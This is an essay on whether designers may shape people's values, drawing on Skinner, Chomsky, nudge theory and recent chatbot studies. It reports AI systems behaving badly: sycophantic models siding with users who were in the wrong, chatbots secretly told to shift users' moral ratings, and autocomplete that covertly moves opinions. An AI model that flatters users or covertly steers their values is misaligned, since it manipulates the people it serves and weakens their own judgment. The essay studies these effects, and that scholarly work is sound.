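# Whether designers may legitimately shape human values and character

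## What does it mean to shape a person's values or character?

To shape a person's values or character is to change what that person cares about, or how they tend to feel, judge and act. Parents do it when they bring up a child to share, and armies do it when they drill recruits to stay calm under fire. Most societies expect some of this. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) trace back to Aristotle the view that education should form desire through habit, and they observe that public health campaigns treat the wish to smoke as a legitimate target for change. People disagree about who may shape others and with what tools, which now include drugs that alter mood and software that adapts to each user. A designer is anyone who sets the features of a drug, product, institution or AI system that others live with, so a head teacher who writes the school rules is a designer too.

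A value is something a person cares about over time and treats as a reason for acting. Someone who values fairness will consistently count unfairness against a plan. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y", which leaves open why A ranks X higher. A commuter who prefers the train to the car may care about the climate, or may just hate parking. If the employer builds a free garage, the commuter who hates parking will start to drive without any change in values. Kanwal and Tran use "preference" more broadly, for four layers of motivation: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These layers can conflict, so a product that serves a person's want may work against one of their goals.

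Character is a person's lasting dispositions to feel, judge and act. Badhwar (2013), in *Moral Character*, includes bad traits as well as good ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* adds that a trait has to hold across situations: we would hardly call someone honest who tells friends the truth but lies to parents and teachers. Character also depends on a person's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), people who never cheat, but only because they fear getting caught, are not honest, since their reason is not that cheating would be dishonest. Changing someone's character is therefore harder than just improving their behaviour, and it is harder to tell whether the attempt has succeeded.

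A flaw is a disposition that someone judges bad for its bearer or for others. Envy is the usual example, since it makes the envious miserable and their neighbours uneasy. People disagree about who should judge and by what standard. Even traits usually called virtues can do harm: people can be generous "to a fault", and courage lets a criminal do worse things than a timid one would dare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply is that full virtue includes practical wisdom, an understanding of what matters in a given situation, and that kind impulses without it are only the raw material of virtue. That definition may keep harmful traits from counting as virtues, but it does not help a designer much, because compassion is easier to increase than wisdom about when to act on it.

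### Shaping, informing, persuading, restricting

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1971) gives the example of a child using a knife dangerously. An adult can take the knife away, which restricts what the child can do but leaves the child as careless as before. Skinner remarks that this is poor preparation for a world with unsafe knives. The adult can instead demonstrate what happens when someone cuts towards their own hand, which informs the child but may not make the child care. Only a third approach shapes the child's character, which is to bring the child up over years to be careful and to care about other people's safety, in the kitchen and later when driving.

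Persuasion is sometimes a way of shaping values. To persuade someone is to offer reasons and let them weigh those reasons, so the word describes a method, whereas "shaping" describes what changes. Most persuasion is meant to change a belief or a single choice, such as which car to buy. But a friend who argues a meat-eater into caring about animals has shaped a value by persuasion. Hardly anyone objects to that. Many would object if the friend had produced the same concern with a pill, and the reason is not obvious.

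### Four cases and three questions

A teacher wants an eight-year-old pupil to become honest, though the pupil has not asked to be changed. Success would require more than getting the pupil to stop copying homework. The pupil would also come to dislike deception, look for honest friends and stop laughing at certain stories about clever swindles.

A tablet that lowers aggression dampens a person's anger without giving them reasons to be gentle. In 1955 Skinner expected drugs to keep "the motivational and emotional conditions of normal life" in any desired state, a forecast Carl Rogers quoted in *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*. Using such means to make people morally better is now called moral enhancement and has a large literature. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition distinguish the fully virtuous, who act well without inner struggle, from the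 merely self-controlled, who have to master a contrary desire. A person on the tablet no longer struggles, but it is debatable whether the tablet has brought them any closer to virtue.

A user tells an AI assistant that envy of her sister is spoiling their friendship, and asks for help becoming less envious. The assistant might suggest exercises or talk through what she thinks her sister's success takes from her. It might also quietly filter news of her sister's promotions out of her feed, which would spare her some pain but would not make her less prone to envy.

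Suppose the maker of a companion app, a chat program that people treat as a friend, secretly tunes it to make its users more forgiving. Over some months they become more forgiving. They make up with old friends, and they also complain less when the maker raises the price.

Arguments about such cases often confuse three questions. The first is whether the result leaves the people affected, and those around them, better off. The second is whether the method engages a person's judgment or manipulates them by bypassing or exploiting it. The third is whether this particular person or body has standing, meaning the authority to influence another's values. A good result does not settle the other two questions. A man may become calmer whether a doctor prescribes the tablet he wants or his flatmate stirs it into his coffee, but the flatmate bypasses his judgment. A stranger at the playground fence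 who gave the pupil the teacher's lessons word for word would be using the teacher's method without the teacher's standing. Nor does a bad result show that the method or standing was at fault. The assistant's user might openly be given exactly the help she asked for, find that envy had been driving her ambition, and regret the result, perhaps without having a complaint. An influence is legitimate when the person affected has no justified complaint against the method or whoever used it, whether or not the result is good.

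In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, Skinner asked what right a therapist has to manipulate the conditions that govern someone's behaviour. He noted that the public asks this about governments and businesses more often than about psychotherapists. He explained this by saying that therapists either have not shown any threatening power or, like Rogers, deny that they control anyone.

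### A designer at work

Skinner's 1948 novel *Walden Two* imagines an experimental community that deliberately shapes its members' character. Its founder, Frazier, tells visitors that the children there hardly know envy or jealousy. He thinks jealousy is useful in a competitive world, where it gives people the energy to attack whatever frustrates them, and he insists on making sure an emotion is no longer needed before removing it. Nobody in Walden Two solves problems by attacking others, so he concludes that jealousy can be removed there.

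This training starts at three or four, and all ethical training ends by the age of six. Each child gets a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later in the day if it is still untouched. The adults ask the children to watch their own behaviour while looking at the lollipops. Then the adults hide the lollipops, ask whether anyone feels less tense, and start an interesting game. When they repeat the exercise a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a later version, the children wear them round their necks for hours. In another lesson, tired, hungry children stand for five minutes in front of steaming soup. At first they may joke and sing to pass the time, but later they must keep silent. Finally, a coin toss decides which half of the group sits down to eat and which half stands for another five minutes. Frazier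 says that any resentment is directed at luck and seldom at the children who are eating.

Castle is appalled, and he raises three different objections without distinguishing them. He attacks the method when he calls the lessons sadistic. Frazier answers that the community never punishes, that it raises the difficulty in small steps, and that an ordinary childhood inflicts worse frustrations at random, making a few people brave and many fearful. "What is the virtue of accident?" he asks. Castle attacks the result when he says that Frazier has "taken the mainspring out of the watch", and Frazier replies that this is an experimental question to which Castle has the wrong answer. Castle then challenges Frazier's right to do the training at all, by observing that the system has usurped the place of religion. Frazier replies only that "Ethical training belongs to the community." No experiment could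 support that claim, because a trial with soup and lollipops might show that the training works and how much it hurts, but not that Frazier was entitled to run it.

The novel is worth nothing as evidence, since Skinner invented both the community and its children. He acknowledged this weakness in the book, where Burris suspects that Frazier has not tested most of his practices and is "working on faith", and worries that the silent stage might leave children silently resentful. Elsewhere Frazier admits to a single ruling idea, the control of human behaviour, which began as a selfish wish to dominate. *Skinner's Utopia*, a 1971 profile in Time, printed that confession and called Frazier Skinner's alter ego.

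Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* bases its theory of control on reinforcement, the process by which a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. To control people, in his sense, is to arrange conditions that change how likely they are to act in some way. A teacher who merely selects the reading does this, and so does a therapist who merely suggests a different job. Giving reasons is also control, because a reason describes the likely consequences of an act, and the description moves only those whose past has taught them to respond to words. On this account, approved methods differ from condemned ones mainly in how strong and how visible they are. People denounce brainwashing because the control is obvious, but accept argument because it is weak and because whoever uses it escapes blame when things go wrong. If Skinner is right, persuading people is not different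 in kind from shaping them.

B. F. Skinner wrote that the task is to free people "not from control, but from certain kinds of control", and he judged each kind by its consequences, including painful ones that arrive late. He quoted Rousseau's advice that teachers let a child believe he is in charge while they secretly decide what he will want, and commented that benevolence is no guarantee against the misuse of power. He thought the most dangerous system of slavery would be one designed so well that the slaves do not revolt.

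### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, attacked the claim that persuasion is one more form of control. He argued that if persuasion only meant pointing to pleasant or unpleasant consequences, an argument would persuade just as well with its steps in random order. It does not, because a rational listener asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and Skinner's vocabulary of stimuli and reinforcement cannot describe that relation. Nor is persuasion always weak, since a doctor's good argument about lung cancer may change a smoker's habits as much as any system of rewards. Chomsky also rejected Skinner's claim that we change "verbal behavior, not opinions", because it absurdly implies that a torturer who makes a victim repeat that the earth stands still has changed the victim's opinion.

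Chomsky's objection seems right about adults. A person can check an argument and reject it if they find a flaw, but a pill gives them nothing to check. However, Chomsky limits his point to rational people, and it doesn't answer Skinner's remark about prior training. Someone has to teach children to follow arguments before arguments can persuade them, and that teaching can't rely on argument alone. So the objection is more useful for distinguishing a friend who offers reasons from one who offers a pill than for explaining what a teacher may do with an eight-year-old.

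Chomsky also objected to Skinner's account of what designers should aim for. Skinner proposed that they take the survival of their culture as their guiding value. Chomsky asked whether a culture that changes has survived or died, and whether anyone should want a thousand-year Reich to last. Rogers had made a calmer version of the point in the 1950s, arguing that designers can use the same psychological knowledge to produce passive followers or independent citizens, and that the knowledge does not determine which they should produce. Chomsky went further, arguing that nothing in Skinner's scheme rules out a well-run concentration camp whose inmates all behave for fear of the ovens. This is unfair, because Skinner wanted to eliminate rule by threat, which he classed with the slave driver's whip. The contented slave is a harder case for him. He held that exploitation eventually has painful consequences,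 but if in some instance it never did, a standard based on those consequences would give no one grounds to object.

Chomsky was scornful of Skinner but did not reject the design of a culture. He wrote that Skinner's libertarian opponents also want social forms that serve human needs better, but disagree with Skinner about what those needs are.

The argument also arises for builders of AI systems in value alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals and conduct fit what people value, or ought to value. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form and revise their preferences partly by interacting with such systems, so a system built to fit those preferences also helps to produce them. Its designers then face Frazier's questions about which changes in people to encourage, by what means and on whose authority.

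## Can a design leave people's values alone?

A designer could try to avoid Frazier's questions by building something useful that leaves people's values as they were. Whether anyone can do this is partly an empirical question. Kanwal and Tran cite an early hint from social networks, an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed, even though nobody had argued with them. Passing moods are not values, but chatbots come closer to influencing values because people ask them what to do about a job offer or a quarrel. Several groups of researchers have now tested how such conversations affect people's judgment.

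### Chatbots told to change moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral the conduct was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds they discussed the scenario, and the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and move ratings of exactly 5 in a random direction. In the other four rounds they talked to a different chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After each conversation they rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

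The persuading chatbot was instructed to act as an "ethics dialogue coach" with a neutral position and never to reveal which way it was pushing. It was to make people stricter by raising matters such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a role, or more lenient by raising motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone.

Twenty-six of the 47 returning participants had given both low and high ratings, so the chatbot had urged them toward strictness in some rounds and leniency in others. Where it urged strictness, their mean rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Where it urged leniency, their mean fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 two weeks later. In the rounds about cats and dogs, their mean hardly moved from 5.4. The chatbot had urged leniency at least once on all 47, and their mean in those rounds fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later.

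Some of this might have happened without any persuasion. Someone who gives the manager a 3 today might have said 4 or 5 in a different mood. People whose first answer was unusually high or low for them will tend to answer closer to their usual rating next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Because the chatbot's direction depended on the first rating, it nearly always pushed the way the rating was likely to drift anyway. The steady average in the control rounds does not rule this out, since low ratings drifting up and high ratings drifting down would cancel out.

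Teng and colleagues responded by splitting the control ratings at 5 and comparing each set with persuasion rounds that had started in the same range. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved in both directions in the persuasion rounds but had not moved significantly in the matching control rounds, so drift over those few minutes doesn't explain the immediate effect. The two-week result is weaker because by then the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, though nobody had argued for leniency in those rounds. The researchers point out that the persuaded ratings held steady between the second and third measurements, but a rating that has already fallen has less room to regress. A better test of persistence would compare the total change since the first rating in the persuasion and control rounds.

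Another limitation of the control is that talking about cats gave participants no reason to reconsider the manager, so they could simply repeat the number they remembered. Five minutes of thought about the manager, even with an undirected partner, might have produced a fresh rating and with it some regression. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice its influence.

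Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the regression problem by assigning people at random to one of two chatbots, whatever their starting views. Both chatbots used OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which bases morality on rules such as never killing an innocent person, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. The 124 participants judged twenty moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with their assigned chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

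The researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, a method that estimates utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. It compares dilemmas in which a harmful act would do more good than harm with dilemmas in which it would not. If a person rejects a share *b* of the beneficial harms and a share *p* of the pointless ones, the utilitarian score is U = *p* − *b*, because someone who ignored consequences would reject both kinds equally often. The deontological score is D = *b* / (1 − U), which estimates how often the person rejects harm when consequences do not determine their answer. Someone who rejects 90% of pointless harms and 60% of beneficial ones scores U = 0.3 and D ≈ 0.86.

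Each chatbot raised the score it was built to raise and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups alike, so it cannot have produced these gaps.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be too strong, since participants were answering dilemmas they had already discussed, and someone who just remembered their conclusions would score the same. A second experiment gives the claim slightly more support, because the changes carried over to participants' views of social and political policies. But both teams chose in advance which way to shift people's views, which a designer who wants to leave people's values alone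 would not do.

### Chatbots with no target

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something much closer to a neutral chatbot. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbots to support the participant's thinking without advocating any values or recommending a decision. The rest first read a fixed list of considerations drawn from the same three models. Everyone then wrote their advice and filled in a standard questionnaire that measures how much weight a person gives to different values.

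People who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than people who had read the list. Most of the difference came from self-enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power. All three chatbots shifted people's values in much the same direction, by between about a third and a half of a standard deviation. One task later, with no AI involved, the shift had almost disappeared.

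Values last, so a shift that fades by the next task is less a change of values than a change in which values weigh most with a person at that moment. Such a shift can still matter a great deal, because decisions outlast the state of mind in which people make them. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner wants to stay. A chatbot might recommend nothing but spend most of the conversation on the person's career. If the person accepts the job that afternoon, returning to their usual priorities by evening won't help much, because they will already have made the decision.

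Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a company could not detect this effect by asking customers what they thought of the product.

A product can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. Still, it can happen without the maker of a companion app intending it.

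### Flattery and autocomplete

Commercial chatbots tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with users too much or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also selected posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only cases in which readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

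The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

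The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot talking people into apologies. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which is a problem for any designer who hopes to stay out of users' quarrels. The experiments also showed a change only in how people judged one conflict after one conversation. Someone who is told every week that they were right might slowly become a person who doesn't apologise, but experiments this short can't detect such a change of character.

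Autocomplete can shift people's opinions, and it is easier to overlook than a chatbot that takes sides. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues gave people a writing tool whose suggestions favoured one side of public questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's stated opinions moved towards the tool's side, even among those who used none of the suggested text, Scientific American reported. In a second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers had measured opinions weeks beforehand, and a control group did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Telling people about the bias before or after the task made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete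 Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. An opinion about whether felons should vote is narrower than a value, but the failure of the warnings matters to designers, who often hope that a label will be enough to prevent this kind of influence.

### Ordinary conversations

Experiments can show that a chatbot is able to change people's judgments, but not how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for what they call disempowerment, which includes holding false beliefs, making value judgments that don't reflect one's own values, and acting against those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces this person that the forest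 is scrubland, they hold a false belief. If they know what the forest is worth, but the chatbot pressures them into ranking economic needs above it when that isn't really their view, it has distorted their value judgment.

Transcripts seldom reveal a user's own values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, meaning that a user hands moral judgment over to the chatbot. In moderate cases the user regularly treats the chatbot as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person. In severe cases the user systematically relies on it for moral judgment. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, about 1 in 210 were moderate and about 1 in 70 were mild. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most affected, with roughly 8% having moderate or severe potential for some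 kind of distortion.

Another Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater could confuse moderate cases with severe ones and still meet that standard. Because moderate cases are ten times as common, rating even a small share of them as severe could substantially inflate the severe rate, so that rate is a rough estimate.

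In this sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. They warn that this is not reassuring, since they could detect a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. More data alone would not solve the problem, because someone whose values had really changed would judge the result by their new values and might have nothing to regret.

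Users mostly asked for these verdicts. A typical user asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude told them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues assume that each person has values of their own to discover, an idea they trace to Carl Rogers. This is hard to reconcile with Kanwal and Tran's view that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use. If Kanwal and Tran are right, people may have no untouched set of values that designers could leave alone or use as a baseline for measuring distortion.

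### The argument from inevitability

This easily leads to the conclusion that objections to shaping people are confused. The argument is that every design influences the people who use it, so designers can choose only how to influence them. Since careful influence is better than careless influence, designers may decide which values to encourage. Frazier relied on the same idea when he asked what was virtuous about accident.

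The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this argument in *Nudge* (2008). Whoever runs a school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what the children take. A pension scheme has to either enrol employees who never return the form or leave them out, and many of them never change the default. Since no arrangement is neutral, Thaler and Sunstein recommend the one that makes people better off by their own judgment, as long as they can easily choose otherwise.

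That modest proposal concerns choices. An employee whose firm enrols her in a savings plan by default may save for forty years without coming to value thrift. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended the argument to morality in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It can reveal a serious condition before birth, and the parents then face a decision about abortion that earlier generations did not face. Even declining the scan becomes a choice that they may have to defend. Engineers who only wanted a clear picture have changed what parents are responsible for. Verbeek concluded that designers should try to anticipate such effects and design for good ones.

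Kanwal and Tran apply the argument to AI. They call preventing AI systems from influencing preferences "an implausible goal" and want designers to govern that influence instead. They would also limit how far a system may change a person.

It is largely true that a design can't leave people's values alone. Rahman and colleagues forbade their chatbots to take sides and still found a shift. But it doesn't follow that designers may deliberately shape those values. People who live in flats can't avoid making some noise, so they ought to consider how much they make and when, but that doesn't entitle them to play loud music every evening to change their neighbours' taste.

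There is good evidence that designers can't avoid influencing single choices and the priorities people have in mind during a task, but the evidence is much weaker for lasting values. The changes that persisted for two weeks came from chatbots instructed to produce them, while the unintended shift faded within one task. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures, and years of daily use might have effects that one conversation does not. For now, though, a designer who wants to change people's values permanently cannot claim that those values would have changed anyway.

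Designers can also avoid aiming at particular values more easily than they can avoid affecting people's values. A cafeteria must put its food in some order, but a companion app can do without a theory of what its users should become. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that once a company learns its chatbot makes people more concerned with their own advancement, leaving the chatbot unchanged becomes a decision. Correcting it seems to require a view about how self-interested people should be.

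But the company could correct towards each user's own starting point. Rahman and colleagues measured priorities before anyone talked to a chatbot, so they could tell which way people had moved without deciding which way was better. A company can respect a user's starting point without judging it good, even if a defender is right that it deserves no special respect because it is the work of parents, advertisers and luck. Users who dislike their own starting point can ask for help changing it, as the woman who envies her sister does.

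This answer works less well for children. An eight-year-old has few settled values to return to. The argument from inevitability is most persuasive here, because the adults who bring up a child cannot avoid choosing what to encourage. But the fact that someone must choose doesn't show that a software company should.

### Four grades of intention

The argument also leaves out what the designer had in mind. Suppose again that a companion app's users become more forgiving and complain less when the price rises. The app's maker might be connected to this change in four ways.

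The maker of a friendly app may not foresee that it will alter how users treat people who wrong them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with versions trained for warmth. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher. A company that wanted only a kinder tone could therefore get flattery by mistake. Ignorance is a fair excuse if reasonable testing would not have revealed the problem, but a poor one if the company never checked.

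The effect may be foreseen but unwanted. Tests reveal it, and the maker releases the app anyway because people like its friendliness, but would sell the same app without the effect. Research can quickly turn an unforeseen effect into a foreseen one. After those results on warmth, a company that trains its chatbot to be warm can hardly claim to be surprised by the flattery.

The maker may also exploit the effect. It did not set out to make its customers forgiving, but it notices that they put up with price rises and starts to rely on that. Sycophancy is also tempting to exploit. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back, so a company can profit from a feature that makes its users worse at apologising. The experiments show that the motive exists, but not that any company has acted on it.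 Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined over successive generations of its models. If so, companies can resist the motive, and much of this influence is avoidable.

Finally, the maker may intend the effect. It might decide that users ought to be more forgiving, measure how forgiving they are, and adjust the app until they improve. Teng and colleagues did this with moral ratings for an experiment.

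One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the maker would do if the effect disappeared. A maker who had merely foreseen it would carry on as before. One who had exploited it would lose some money and might rethink the next price rise. One who had aimed at it would try something else until users were forgiving again. So even people who judge only by results have a reason to care about intentions. If users start to think they have been forgiving too much, a maker who aimed at their forgiveness will regard that as a fault in the product. This gives at least one answer to Frazier's question about accident, since when an effect is accidental, nobody is ready to bring it back if people change their minds.

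The line between intended and unintended influence is not always sharp. A company may test fifty versions of an app and keep whichever one holds users longest. If that version works by making people lonelier, the selection favours loneliness much as a deliberate aim would, even if nobody at the company intended it. Engineers call the underlying problem an influence incentive, meaning that the system can better meet its objective by changing people's preferences.

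A higher grade also does not always mean a worse act. The assistant that openly helps a woman with her envy, at her request, aims to change her character. A company that sells an app it expects to leave lonely teenagers more isolated acts far worse, even though it does not aim to change anyone's character.

### What designers owe

If every design influences people, designers are responsible for the effects and can't excuse themselves by saying that they only built a tool. They have to look for the effects, because users are badly placed to notice them. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the chatbots did not track who had shifted, and warnings did not protect people who used biased autocomplete. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the same advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. They suggest that regulators could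 require tests of a model's behaviour before release. Tests could also cover users, both straight after a conversation and later, because the shift in priorities faded and a company that measured only the next day might miss it.

Being responsible for a design's effects on people does not give designers a right to decide what character someone should have. A critic could say that the two can't be separated, because whoever removes a bad effect must have a good one in mind. The sycophancy experiments illustrate this objection well. If users take a neutral reply as approval, a chatbot told about a quarrel will push the user one way or the other, and its designer has to decide which.

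The designer still has to decide something, but can set a standard for the chatbot's replies instead of a goal for the user. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A designer can require the chatbot to mention it because an adviser who leaves out one side of a quarrel gives bad advice. Some users will apologise more as a result, and others will hear the other side and still think they were right. A designer who aimed for apologies would have to count that second group as failures and keep trying to get them to apologise.

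## What separates legitimate influence on values from manipulation?

A woman who asks an assistant for help with her envy might get the result she wanted and still have a fair complaint about how the assistant achieved it. Some philosophers would ask what she agreed to beforehand, or what she would say afterwards. Others would ask whether the change fits with the rest of what she wants, or how it came about. These tests often lead to different conclusions, and each has counterexamples.

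### Consent given beforehand

The obvious safeguard is to ask people first, which a flatmate who stirs a tablet into someone's coffee fails to do. But people can only consent to what they roughly understand, and a change of values may be hard to understand in advance.

In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they would never go back but can't explain why to a human. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it changes your core preferences and you can't know what it is like until you have it. So you can't work out beforehand how much you would enjoy being a vampire. It is also unclear whose opinion should count, since the human and the vampire will judge the change by different standards. Declining is no safer, because you don't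 know what you would be missing.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, thinks that ordinary decisions can have the same structure, such as when people decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. Under standard decision theory, they should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total. Paul argues that they can't assign the values this requires. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she can't know what red looks like, or whether it will delight or frighten her. According to Bykvist's (2015) summary of Paul's solution in *Transformative Experience*, such a choice can be rational if people value the discovery itself, whether or not the experience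 turns out well.

Other philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so people often know enough about them to choose rationally. Someone who has cared for a baby brother, for example, knows something about parenthood. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes cases in which a later event transforms a person from cases in which the choice itself does, and suggests that only the second kind might pose a problem for standard theories of rational choice.

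Even if Paul is right about what rational choice requires, consent may require less. Patients consent to operations they have never had. If a doctor truthfully tells a patient that nobody can predict how being calmer will feel, and he takes the tablet anyway, he has accepted that risk. He could complain if the doctor had hidden a known effect, but hardly because the calm differed from what he had imagined. Still, his consent doesn't show that the change will suit him, and a designer shouldn't assume it does.

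Gradual change is harder to fit into this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Having coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does the dinner that follows, yet decades later the couple may have become people they could not have imagined. They agreed to each step but never to the overall change. Someone who chats to a companion app each evening is in much the same position, except that the app's maker may have known from the start where the conversations would lead.

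Consent also can't be necessary for every legitimate influence. It would be odd to expect a friend to ask permission before arguing a meat-eater into caring about animals. The meat-eater can disagree, change the subject or leave.

### Approval given afterwards

If people can't judge a change in advance, perhaps they can judge it later. Thaler and Sunstein assess nudges, such as default pension plans, by whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean the judgment a person would make after the nudge, given unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. The designer doesn't have to ask the person, as long as the designer can work out what the answer would be.

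Later approval is an unreliable test of an influence because the influence can produce that approval. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to stay child-free but knows that adopting a child would reverse that preference, because parents bond with their children. Suppose the government nudges this person into adopting. They will be glad of it, so the nudge passes the test, even though the government steered them towards something they didn't want and changed what they wanted. Users of the companion app would approve even more readily, because the app has made them more forgiving and they may well forgive the company for changing them. Engineers face the same problem when they write users' approval into an AI system's objective.

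Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to make it, even when nobody else is involved. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. A woman has a virus that, for the next three months, would give any child she conceived a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. She should obviously wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has, wouldn't exchange it for another, and so will be glad she didn't wait.

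Sunstein himself now sees a problem with the test. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that it gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. The reluctant parent would also have been content without children. A nudge in either direction would pass the test, so a government can't use it to decide which way to nudge, or whether to nudge at all.

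Pettigrew also rejects judging a nudge by whether people would approve of it both before and after, because a bad nudge could pass this test. Someone might slightly prefer being a parent, both now and after adopting, and so approve of a nudge to adopt at both times, even though adopting would make their satisfaction with life in general collapse.

Pettigrew proposes that people weigh up the values of their past, present and future selves. In his example, the reluctant parent now values a child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but would value being a parent at 128 after adopting. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying child-free scores 12, since their values would not change. The person who would become unhappy now values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but would value parenthood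 at 12 after adopting. For them, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. On Pettigrew's account, a nudge is legitimate only if these weighted scores favour it both before and after.

This gives a sensible answer for the person who would become unhappy. But it also permits the government to nudge the reluctant parent, a case where Pettigrew had suggested nudging seems wrong. Changing the weights would hardly help, because with his numbers parenthood comes out ahead beforehand unless the present self gets about 97% of the weight. Anyone able to make people adore the result could therefore outweigh almost any reluctance they feel now. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but a person may not want to become someone else even if that future self would be decent.

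He also admits that many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, so a designer has no existing view of theirs to discover, and the nudge may determine their answer.

Regret is usually better evidence than approval of whether an influence was legitimate, at least when the influence tends to make people approve of it. If the app has made its users more forgiving and they still resent what its maker did, their resentment is some evidence of manipulation. But even regret doesn't prove that a complaint is justified. The woman who loses her ambition along with her envy, for example, may regret the change without having been wronged.

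### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt suggested a different way of judging desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call higher-order desires. Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave a drug equally strongly, one who hates the craving and one who is content with it. He thought that the contented addict takes the drug of his own free will, while the other is driven by a force he doesn't identify with.

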